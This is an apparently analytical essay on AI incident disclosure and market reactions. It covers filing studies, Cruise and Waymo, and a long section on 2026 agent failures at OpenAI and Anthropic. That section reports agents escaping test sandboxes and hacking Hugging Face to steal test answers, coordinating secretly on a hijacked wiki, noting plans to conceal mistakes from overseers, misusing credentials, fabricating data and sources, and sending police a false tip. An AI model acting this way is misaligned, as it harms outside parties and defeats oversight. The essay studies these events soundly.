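*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) uses the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Its organisers define an incident broadly and ask people to submit anything they are unsure about. The study linked 307 of 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 to 21 listed American companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307. Most of the unlinked incidents involved private companies, individuals, or organisations that the study could not identify with confidence.

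For each of the 307 incidents, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the next 12 months and recorded the most specific mention:

| Most specific mention | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or similar matter | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the technology or the type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
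| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the type of harm involved. For example, a company whose chatbot gave someone dangerous advice might have warned only that chatbots could infringe copyright.

Most of the seven incidents in the first two rows had cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless taxi subsidiary. None of the 57 generative AI errors appeared in a filing, even through a related lawsuit.

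These results don't show that companies broke the law or hid anything. The press had already reported all 307 incidents, and 215 of them did only limited harm. A company may also have discussed an incident on its website or in a call with investors, which the study did not cover. Severe incidents appeared in the filings slightly more often (2 of 42, compared with 4 of the 215 limited ones), but the numbers are too small to show whether severity affects disclosure. The study leaves out failures the press never reported, so it can't show how many AI failures companies keep secret.

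In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had warned investors about the kind of risk each incident involved. They matched 1,901 incidents to company filings, using language models to label both. In half of the incidents, the company mentioned that kind of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

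Companies warned of the relevant risk in 67% of the incidents in which a system malfunctioned, gave false information or had a security weakness, but in only 2% of those that harmed society at large, such as through disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies mention a harm when someone can make them pay for it. A person injured by a driverless car can sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any individual a legal claim.

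Companies now issue general warnings about AI risk much more often. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, though many gave little detail. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, the share of incidents without a relevant warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But after almost nine in ten incidents covered by an existing warning, companies left the warning unchanged or made edits that added nothing about the risk.

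Neither study covers the labs that were still private. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in Allmendinger and colleagues' sample except Alphabet. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, by Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, proposes adding a dedicated item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, which companies already use to report cyberattacks. It also proposes making more large private companies report publicly. Like the rule on cyberattacks, the proposal would cover only material incidents.

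### How share prices react to AI incidents

Companies report few AI incidents themselves, so event studies of these incidents probably measure mainly how investors react when someone else reports them. These studies are therefore more like studies of cyberattacks exposed by outsiders than studies of voluntary disclosure.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. If abnormal returns vary by 2% a day, the average loss over three days would have to be about 0.6% to be statistically significant in a sample of this size, which is similar to the estimated losses from data breaches.

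Small companies lost more than large ones, as they did after cyberattacks. Recent failures also cost more than older ones, perhaps because more of a company's expected profit now depends on AI. Accuracy failures hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors seem to care most about whether the product works, which affects every customer, and least about harms that fall on particular groups.

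*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average short-term CAR of −21.04% for five American companies. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The five companies' average loss is about three times the average for the most serious product recalls that Bernon and colleagues studied, and more than half of what companies lost when regulators exposed false accounts.

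One disastrous case could hardly explain the average by itself. If four of the companies had lost 1% each, the fifth would have had to lose about 101%, more than its entire value, so at least two of the five must have had substantial losses. Ordinary noise is also an unlikely explanation. If daily abnormal returns vary by 2%, chance would produce an average this large only over a window of several months.

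The companies may instead have been in trouble for other reasons. Durongkadej and colleagues found that financial companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than those without. They attribute this to the incidents, but a struggling bank may be more likely to have AI failures, and its shares are likely to fall sharply on any bad news. With only five companies, it is very hard to separate the two explanations, so these are better treated as unusual cases than as a basis for predicting how markets will react to the next AI incident.

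The industry's 0.13% loss is also weak evidence of contagion. If each company had one incident and the sector's abnormal returns varied by 0.8% a day, the average would have a standard error of about 0.6%, several times the measured loss.

General warnings may soften the reaction to an incident. Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), as reported by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less when the company had already disclosed the relevant AI risk. Investors may have already allowed for the risk, or they may expect fewer lawsuits from shareholders who feel misled. The finding may also reflect company size, if large companies issue more warnings and their shares react less to any one incident. But if the warnings do reduce the loss, a company can gain some protection by publishing a general warning without admitting to any specific failure.

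### Google's Bard error

The best-known share price fall after an AI mistake followed an error that hurt nobody. In February 2023, Google published a demonstration in which its new chatbot, Bard, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken one in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% on 8 February, after the press noticed the mistake, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value. The American market fell about 1.1% that day, so the abnormal return was roughly −6.6% if Alphabet normally moved in line with the market.

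Correcting the answer would have cost Google almost nothing, but the loss should not all be counted as a reputational penalty. Microsoft had presented a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the day before, and Google held its own AI event on the day its shares fell. Investors had good reason to wonder whether Google was falling behind in search, its most profitable business. The error gave them evidence about Google's competence but little about whether its products were dangerous.

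Zillow's shares fell by about a quarter in one day in November 2021, after it announced that it would close its home-buying business. Its algorithm had helped cause it to overpay for houses, and Zillow itself bore the loss. The company also reported poor results and announced large job cuts at the same time.

Neither case is a good guide to agent failures at AI labs. An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task may be dangerous because it is capable. Investors could then decide that it is less safe but more capable than they had thought, and the share price would show only the net effect.

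### Is AI risk priced into shares?

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) studied whether AI risk is "priced", meaning that investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to it. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used a statistical model to group them by topic, and matched the topics to an existing classification of AI risks. This produced a daily measure of news coverage for each of four categories: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

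Shen then estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to unexpected changes in this coverage:

share's return = alpha + beta × unexpected change in AI-risk news + effect of standard market factors

"Return" here means the return above the interest rate on safe assets. A company with a high beta tends to do well when coverage of that category rises unexpectedly. Each month, Shen compared the fifth of shares with the highest betas to the fifth with the lowest.

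Only misinformation made a reliable difference to returns. After adjustment for standard market factors, shares with high misinformation betas returned 0.49% to 0.57% a month (about 6% to 7% a year) more than shares with low ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant.

Coverage in this category peaked mainly around government action, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders, so the category's name is misleading. Shen suggests that rising coverage usually meant AI policy was becoming clearer. Shares that benefit from clarity do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. This explanation would fit the drug cases in which the whole industry lost value when investors expected new rules.

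Even this result is fragile. When Shen measured the betas again in the month after sorting the shares, the gap between the top and bottom groups had shrunk to about 5% of its original size, so most of the apparent difference in sensitivity was temporary or due to chance. The misinformation measure also uses only one of the 14 news topics, and that topic contributes to two other categories.

The paper provides almost no evidence about individual AI incidents. The classification includes a category for AI safety, failures and limitations, but the matching gave it no weight, so Shen never tested it. Even a test would not have shown how a company's shares react to an AI failure, because it would have measured whether investors demand a higher return for that risk. Investors who own shares in many companies can spread the risk, so they don't need a higher return for it, even though the shares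 of the company that fails can fall sharply.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. When Cruise staff met regulators the next day, they played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff had intended the video to show what happened without their having to explain it, but connection problems had interrupted it. It also found that Cruise's managers had been preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision.

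Cruise had a strong defence on that point, as Johnson & Johnson had after the Tylenol poisonings. But it told regulators only the part of the story that cleared it. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits for driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Its chief executive resigned in November. In December it dismissed nine other executives and laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff.

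In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay about $2.1 million in penalties over what it had told the authorities: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal car safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors reported $478 million in costs for restructuring Cruise, more than 200 times the total penalties. In December 2024, it stopped funding the taxi business.

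Cruise's incomplete account of the accident probably made the suspension harder to reverse and lost the company the trust of regulators whose permission it needed, but nobody can say how much of the collapse it caused. California also considered the cars unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at once. Cruise had been losing billions of dollars before the accident, and General Motors blamed the eventual closure on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition.

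General Motors' share price is also inconclusive. On the day California suspended the permits, the company published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, which spread that day to one of its most profitable factories. An event study could not separate the effect of the suspension from the effects of the other news. The $478 million charge was about 1.2% of the company's market value of roughly $40 billion, so its effect would have been hard to detect even on a day without other news.

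### Waymo's recalls and pauses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a less serious run of failures in 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a section closed for construction. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It said there had been no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

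Unlike Cruise, Waymo kept operating on city streets, where it was giving more than half a million rides a week. Better relations with regulators may explain this, but entering a closed road is also much less serious than dragging an injured person, so the two cases can't show how much Waymo gained from any greater openness. Waymo's recalls were also not voluntary disclosures, because carmakers have to report safety recalls to the federal regulator.

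There is no good evidence that Alphabet's shares moved in response to any of this, and Waymo is too small a part of Alphabet for a flat share price to show much about how investors reacted. Seventeen of the incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla studied involved Waymo, but none of them was among the seven that companies disclosed in their filings, either specifically or through a related legal matter.

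Waymo's own business would be a better place to look for a penalty. If customers or investors thought less of the company after the pauses, that should show up in the number of rides or in the price outside investors pay when Waymo next raises money. Waymo's growth since Cruise closed suggests that Cruise's disgrace did not permanently deter passengers from using driverless taxis, although Waymo also gained from losing a competitor.

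## Agent failures disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged dozens of agent failures, most of which happened while the companies were testing or training their models. Neither company was publicly traded at the time, so the first consequences came from governments, the press and customers. The labs volunteered some of the failures, but others came out only after an affected company or an outside researcher spoke up, so reactions to voluntary and prompted disclosures can be compared.

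### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company did not know whose model was responsible. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released that month, and a more capable prototype that it never planned to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports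 that hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have come forward on its own. The company says its security team noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face had already started containing the attack when the two companies made contact. Kahn dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. If that is right, OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of finding out. But by then Hugging Face had made the attack public and held detailed records of it, so silence would have been risky. Like Johnson & Johnson after the Tylenol poisonings, OpenAI was responding to harm that people already knew about.

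OpenAI's first account was short. Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, asked for more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that it was still investigating.

On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face, OpenAI drops new hack details* that, on the same day, Reuters revealed the agents had also reached systems at a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face later clarified that the weakness lay with one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure was unharmed. OpenAI confirmed in its update that its models had got into four accounts on four outside services, but did not name them. The public therefore learned much of the story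 from others, even after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI published its own technical report in late August.

### The German wiki

An earlier failure was still secret at this point. In May and June, OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German programming wiki with messages, apparently to coordinate with each other. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits. Two outside researchers found them by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026).

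The story broke on 4 September, and Reuters reported that day that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. A spokesperson said its legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

In its defense, OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was a security incident, for which companies have established procedures. OpenAI had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and had already published similar examples. It argued that neither it nor the rest of the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and said it was "past time" to write one.

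The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm. But a dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category, and reports under the code go to officials, not the public. The code is therefore not evidence that OpenAI broke a promise by keeping quiet.

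The lack of an industry standard explains why OpenAI did not have to publish, but not why it chose silence in this case. In July, also without a standard, it had voluntarily described how it took a misaligned internal model offline to build new safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for its candor in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. The obvious difference in August was that OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face, so another admission would have been more embarrassing.

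### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published its own framework on 17 September, along with six reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, judged none of the six to be as serious as the Hugging Face breach:

- During training, a version of OpenAI's Astra model wrote notes telling itself to disregard its usual constraints and not to be subservient to people. This happened 27 times.
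- GPT-5.6 Sol, also in training, wrote notes about concealing mistakes from the people overseeing it. OpenAI said this had happened "many" times.
- A model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up.
- A model created a false source for an answer that it had worked out itself. The earliest example dated from October 2025.
- Agents used an internal software system as a message board.
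- Agents that were supposed to use only local files uploaded files to public websites to share them with each other.

The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which failures to report. It waited almost a year to publish the oldest example and gave few figures for judging how common these problems are. The 27 cases, for example, are hard to interpret without the number of training runs in which the model could have behaved this way. In the cyberattack studies, companies tended to announce mild attacks and withhold severe ones. If OpenAI did the same, outsiders would expect to see mild reports like these six.

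More serious incidents came out the following week. Kahn writes that by 26 September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further cases since the Hugging Face breach, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

On 25 September, OpenAI reported that five days earlier an agent had again got out of a test environment and had sent queries to a public chatbot. This was the first such failure it had disclosed since tightening its security on 18 August. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in under three months.

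OpenAI may have had a reason to publish this report quickly. Earlier that week, the research company Transluce said that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not respond to questions about this. If it expected Transluce or someone else to find the chatbot incident too, publishing first would have made sense even for a company that preferred secrecy.

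### Anthropic searches its own tests

OpenAI's admission in July led directly to Anthropic's first disclosure. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published the report on 30 July.

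In all three incidents, the instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, and Claude models attacked real companies as if they were part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

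These disclosures were voluntary in the sense that the failures might otherwise have stayed secret. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic also had less to lose by then, because OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity and Anthropic could present its own failures as milder, which it did in a list of differences at the end of its report. Carmakers also seem to have benefited from announcing recalls after a competitor.

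In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it wrote that they also reflected two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

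An outside disclosure may have contributed to this change. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken connection could not explain those actions. Anthropic's first account was probably an honest preliminary view, but the episode is a reason not to rely on a lab's initial assessment of how serious its own failure was.

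In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident after scanning 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The search covered roughly 3,400 times as many records as the first but found only one more incident. All four had occurred in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. It soon found other failures of a different kind.

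### The false police tip

On 18 July, during a test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and had seen someone matching the description.

Anthropic told the police about the incident on 7 October. Two days later, the police announced it in a statement that mentioned Anthropic's plan to publish a report that day, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

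Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police 81 days after its AI sent them a false homicide tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company took more than two months to discover the tip, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic then took less than three weeks to notify the police, still much longer than the three days it had taken in July. The tip seems to have done little harm, since it apparently did not divert police resources.

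Anthropic's report of 9 October covered a wider set of unintended actions, as Stan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Its models exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have and worked around data access limits. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Models also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but switched off live internet access for its internal tests.

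Anthropic had briefed the White House and informed each agency involved. Officials responded that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, so a voluntary disclosure led to a demand on the whole industry. This did not necessarily hurt Anthropic, which had already done most of what officials asked and might gain if its rivals had to do the same.

### Investigations and lost time

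The legal response was strongest after the Hugging Face breach. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web. A demand to preserve evidence makes a later lawsuit easier. There is no good evidence that any of the affected companies sued.

In a statement included in OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and argued that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret. The statement is weak evidence that Hugging Face was satisfied, because OpenAI chose to publish it and had given Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for cyber defence. But it suggests that a lab can limit the damage by helping the company it has harmed.

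The breach also drew attention to a bill in the US Congress. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the breach as an example, although the draft bill was dated 13 July, before the breach was disclosed. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain severe events that occurred outside structured testing. The breach happened during a test, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

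OpenAI's largest visible setback was the delay to its training, which it paused for two weeks from late July. A larger training run was still on hold in August. Mowshowitz records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI would have had the same reason to pause even if nobody outside the company had known about the breach. The delay therefore resulted mainly from the failure rather than its disclosure, though public scrutiny may have made the pause longer or harder to avoid.

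Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of their training. It introduced a monitoring system that can halt a test and asked outside testers to follow new safety practices. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, before it knew about any of these incidents, so that move should not count as a consequence of the disclosures.

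OpenAI invited the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to check its account, and Anthropic arranged for METR to review its account. These reviews leave the labs with less control over what the public learns, but they also make a reassuring conclusion more believable, much as a regulator can reassure investors by grading a food recall as minor.

### Customers and revenue

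In its S-1, the document a company must file with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic says that its focus on safety may attract business customers, but that a perceived safety lapse could harm it disproportionately. Similarly, companies with strong privacy policies lost more value than others after cyberattacks.

The filing, which became public on 26 October, contains about 94 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports several that relate to agent failures. Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine its research, including safety research, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

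Critics objected to what Anthropic emphasised in its IPO filing, the S-1. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to anyone other than investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. An S-1 exists to inform investors, so the narrow focus is not surprising, but it means a long list of risks in a filing is no substitute for a report on a particular failure.

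Anthropic's revenue gives no clear sign that customers left because of the incidents. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. All of the summer's disclosures fell within the third quarter, which ran from July to September. Growth was slower than before, but Mowshowitz attributes this to models that compared poorly with competitors', a data retention problem and possibly the season.

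A moderate loss of customers would be impossible to see in these figures. Second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, so if the incidents had reduced growth from 47% to 45%, Anthropic would have lost about $230 million in revenue. Changes in the quality of competing models could easily hide a loss of that size. Many businesses also have contracts they can't leave immediately. The police tip and the October report came after the quarter ended.

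A comparison with OpenAI is also inconclusive. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, even though OpenAI had the more serious breach. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers simply left the lab with the worst safety failures. It is consistent with Anthropic's warning that a lapse could do it disproportionate harm, but the difference in model quality is a simpler explanation.

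Customers also had reasons to complain about safeguards. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack in July, the models' safety restrictions blocked much of the work, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In early September, Anthropic announced a system for business customers that monitors for misuse without retaining their data, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Some customers seem to have worried at least as much about Anthropic's handling of their data as about its agents' effects on other people.

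After the breach, the consultancy Forrester warned in *An AI Security Facepalm* that business leaders could no longer treat AI model testing as low-risk. That warning applies to every lab that runs such tests, so it gives customers little reason to switch labs.

### Whether volunteering helped

The disclosures sort roughly as follows:

| Made public | Failure | How it came out | Main consequences |
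|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's misaligned internal model | volunteered | some praise; model taken offline |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face breach | prompted by the affected company | action by states, calls for detail, first training pause |
| 30 July and September | four incidents in Anthropic's tests | volunteered after OpenAI's admission | paused tests, new practices for testers |
| 4 August | Claude's actions in a UK government test | revealed by the tester | further analysis, new practices for testers |
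| 4 September | German wiki | forced by outsiders | criticism of OpenAI's silence, promise of a framework |
| 17 September | OpenAI's six reports | volunteered after the wiki episode | mixed coverage |
| 25 September | OpenAI's second escape from a test environment | volunteered, possibly under pressure | second training pause |
| 9 October | Anthropic's actions on real websites | volunteered, but police announced the tip first | criticism from police, White House demand |

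People seem to have reacted less harshly overall to failures that the companies disclosed voluntarily. But the Hugging Face breach, which drew the strongest response, was also the most serious. Anthropic's models had broken into three companies by the end of July without a comparable reaction from the states, but they had done so on a much smaller scale and through a connection left open by mistake. The states may have been responding to the severity of OpenAI's breach rather than to how it became public.

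The wiki and OpenAI's six reports make a better comparison, because both involved agents communicating in unapproved ways and neither caused much measurable harm. Some of the behaviour in the reports was arguably more disturbing, such as the notes about deceiving people. Yet coverage of the wiki focused on OpenAI's secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, wrote that the episode renewed questions about the company's transparency, whereas Forlini presented the six reports as a push for transparency. This suggests that OpenAI's silence made the reaction to the wiki worse. However, this is only one comparison, and the wiki belonged to someone else, while most of the behaviour in the six reports took place inside OpenAI.

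The police tip is the clearest case of a volunteered failure that still brought harsh criticism. It was trivial compared with the Hugging Face breach, and the police learned about it from Anthropic. But the police were the victims, and they cared that they had gone 81 days without knowing. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also emphasised the months of delay. An outsider can't easily tell whether a lab failed to notice a problem or noticed it and said nothing, so a lab with poor monitoring may get little credit for its honesty.

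Unlike carmakers and food companies, labs also face the suspicion that they disclose failures to promote themselves. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI kept its July report on the misaligned model off its official account because it worried that people would see the report this way. A lab that admits its agents can break into other companies is also advertising how capable they are, whereas a carmaker's admission of faulty brakes gives nobody a reason to buy the car.

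## How AI shares moved around the 2026 disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when they disclosed their agent failures, so investors who thought less of either lab could act on that view only indirectly, such as by selling shares in its part-owners or its suppliers of chips and computing power. The part-owners included Microsoft and SoftBank for OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet for Anthropic. Most of these owners and suppliers are large and have other businesses, so a lab's losses are hard to see in their share prices.

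### How much of a lab's loss reaches its owners

For a company that owns part of a lab, the effect of a fall in the lab's value is

effect on the holder = stake × lab's value × fall in that value ÷ holder's value

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab restructured in October 2025. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so 25% is a generous round figure for the current stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, gives the lab's latest value. If Microsoft is worth about $3 trillion and a disclosure cuts OpenAI's value by 10%, the effect on Microsoft is

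25% × $1,250 billion × 10% ÷ $3,000 billion = 1.0%

If OpenAI lost $125 billion in value, Microsoft's shares would fall by less than they might on an ordinary day. Even if Microsoft's shares are as steady as the least volatile tenth of stocks in Kothari and Warner's data (a daily standard deviation of 1.4%), its abnormal return would have to reach about −2.7% to be statistically significant. To cause a drop that large, OpenAI would have to lose about 26% of its value, or $330 billion, in a day.

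Microsoft also sells computing power to OpenAI, which the formula leaves out. In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue between July and September, about 11% of its total. If a scandal led OpenAI to buy 10% less, Microsoft would lose about 1% of its revenue. But Microsoft sells its own AI products and might win some of the customers OpenAI lost.

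SoftBank's shares should be more sensitive, because OpenAI makes up a much larger part of its value. If the stake were worth half of SoftBank, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower SoftBank's shares by 5%.

### July, September and October

No one appears to have published an estimate of how OpenAI's 21 July admission about Hugging Face or Anthropic's first report on 30 July affected the share price of any company with a stake in either lab.

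For September there is only a rough upper limit on how far the market fell in a day. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that the Nasdaq, an index weighted towards technology shares, fell 1.25% on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August. So none of OpenAI's September disclosures coincided with a larger one-day fall in the index. That rules out a one-day market crash, but individual companies' shares could have fallen much further.

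The market's reaction to the October disclosure is particularly hard to measure because other news had just pushed AI shares down. Anthropic published its report on the false police tip and other unintended actions on 9 October, the day after the Nasdaq's fall. Oracle had lost 5.5%, Nvidia 2.9% and the computing company CoreWeave 8% because the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the $68 billion reported earlier in the press. Part of that gap arose because the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners. An event window that began the day before Anthropic's report would include all of these share losses.

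According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The lower valuation came after the disclosures about the German wiki and the second escape from a test environment, but investors were worried about the company's need for cash and disappointed by its revenue, so the timing alone doesn't show that the disclosures caused it. The $1.4 trillion was also only OpenAI's asking price, which investors had not paid.

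### The fall on 14 September

AI shares moved most clearly after a call for slower development. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that labs had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the idea. When markets opened on Monday, many AI shares fell.

The Asian closing prices below come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), and the American ones from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The morning prices come from Roytburg (2026), *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*.

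| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | investor in OpenAI | −10% |
| SK Hynix | memory chips | more than −6% |
| Micron, Sandisk | memory chips | about −5% |
| Samsung | memory chips | more than −4% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.3% |
| Amazon | data centres, stake in Anthropic | about −1.6% (morning) |
| Meta | data centres, own models | about +1.4% (morning) |
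| Microsoft | data centres, stake in OpenAI | +1.6% (morning) |
| Alphabet | data centres, own models, stake in Anthropic | almost +2% (morning) |

SoftBank fell as much as 13.2% during the day, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets After Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Warn*. In Europe, the chip equipment maker ASML lost more than 4% in early trading, and Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply data centres, also fell.

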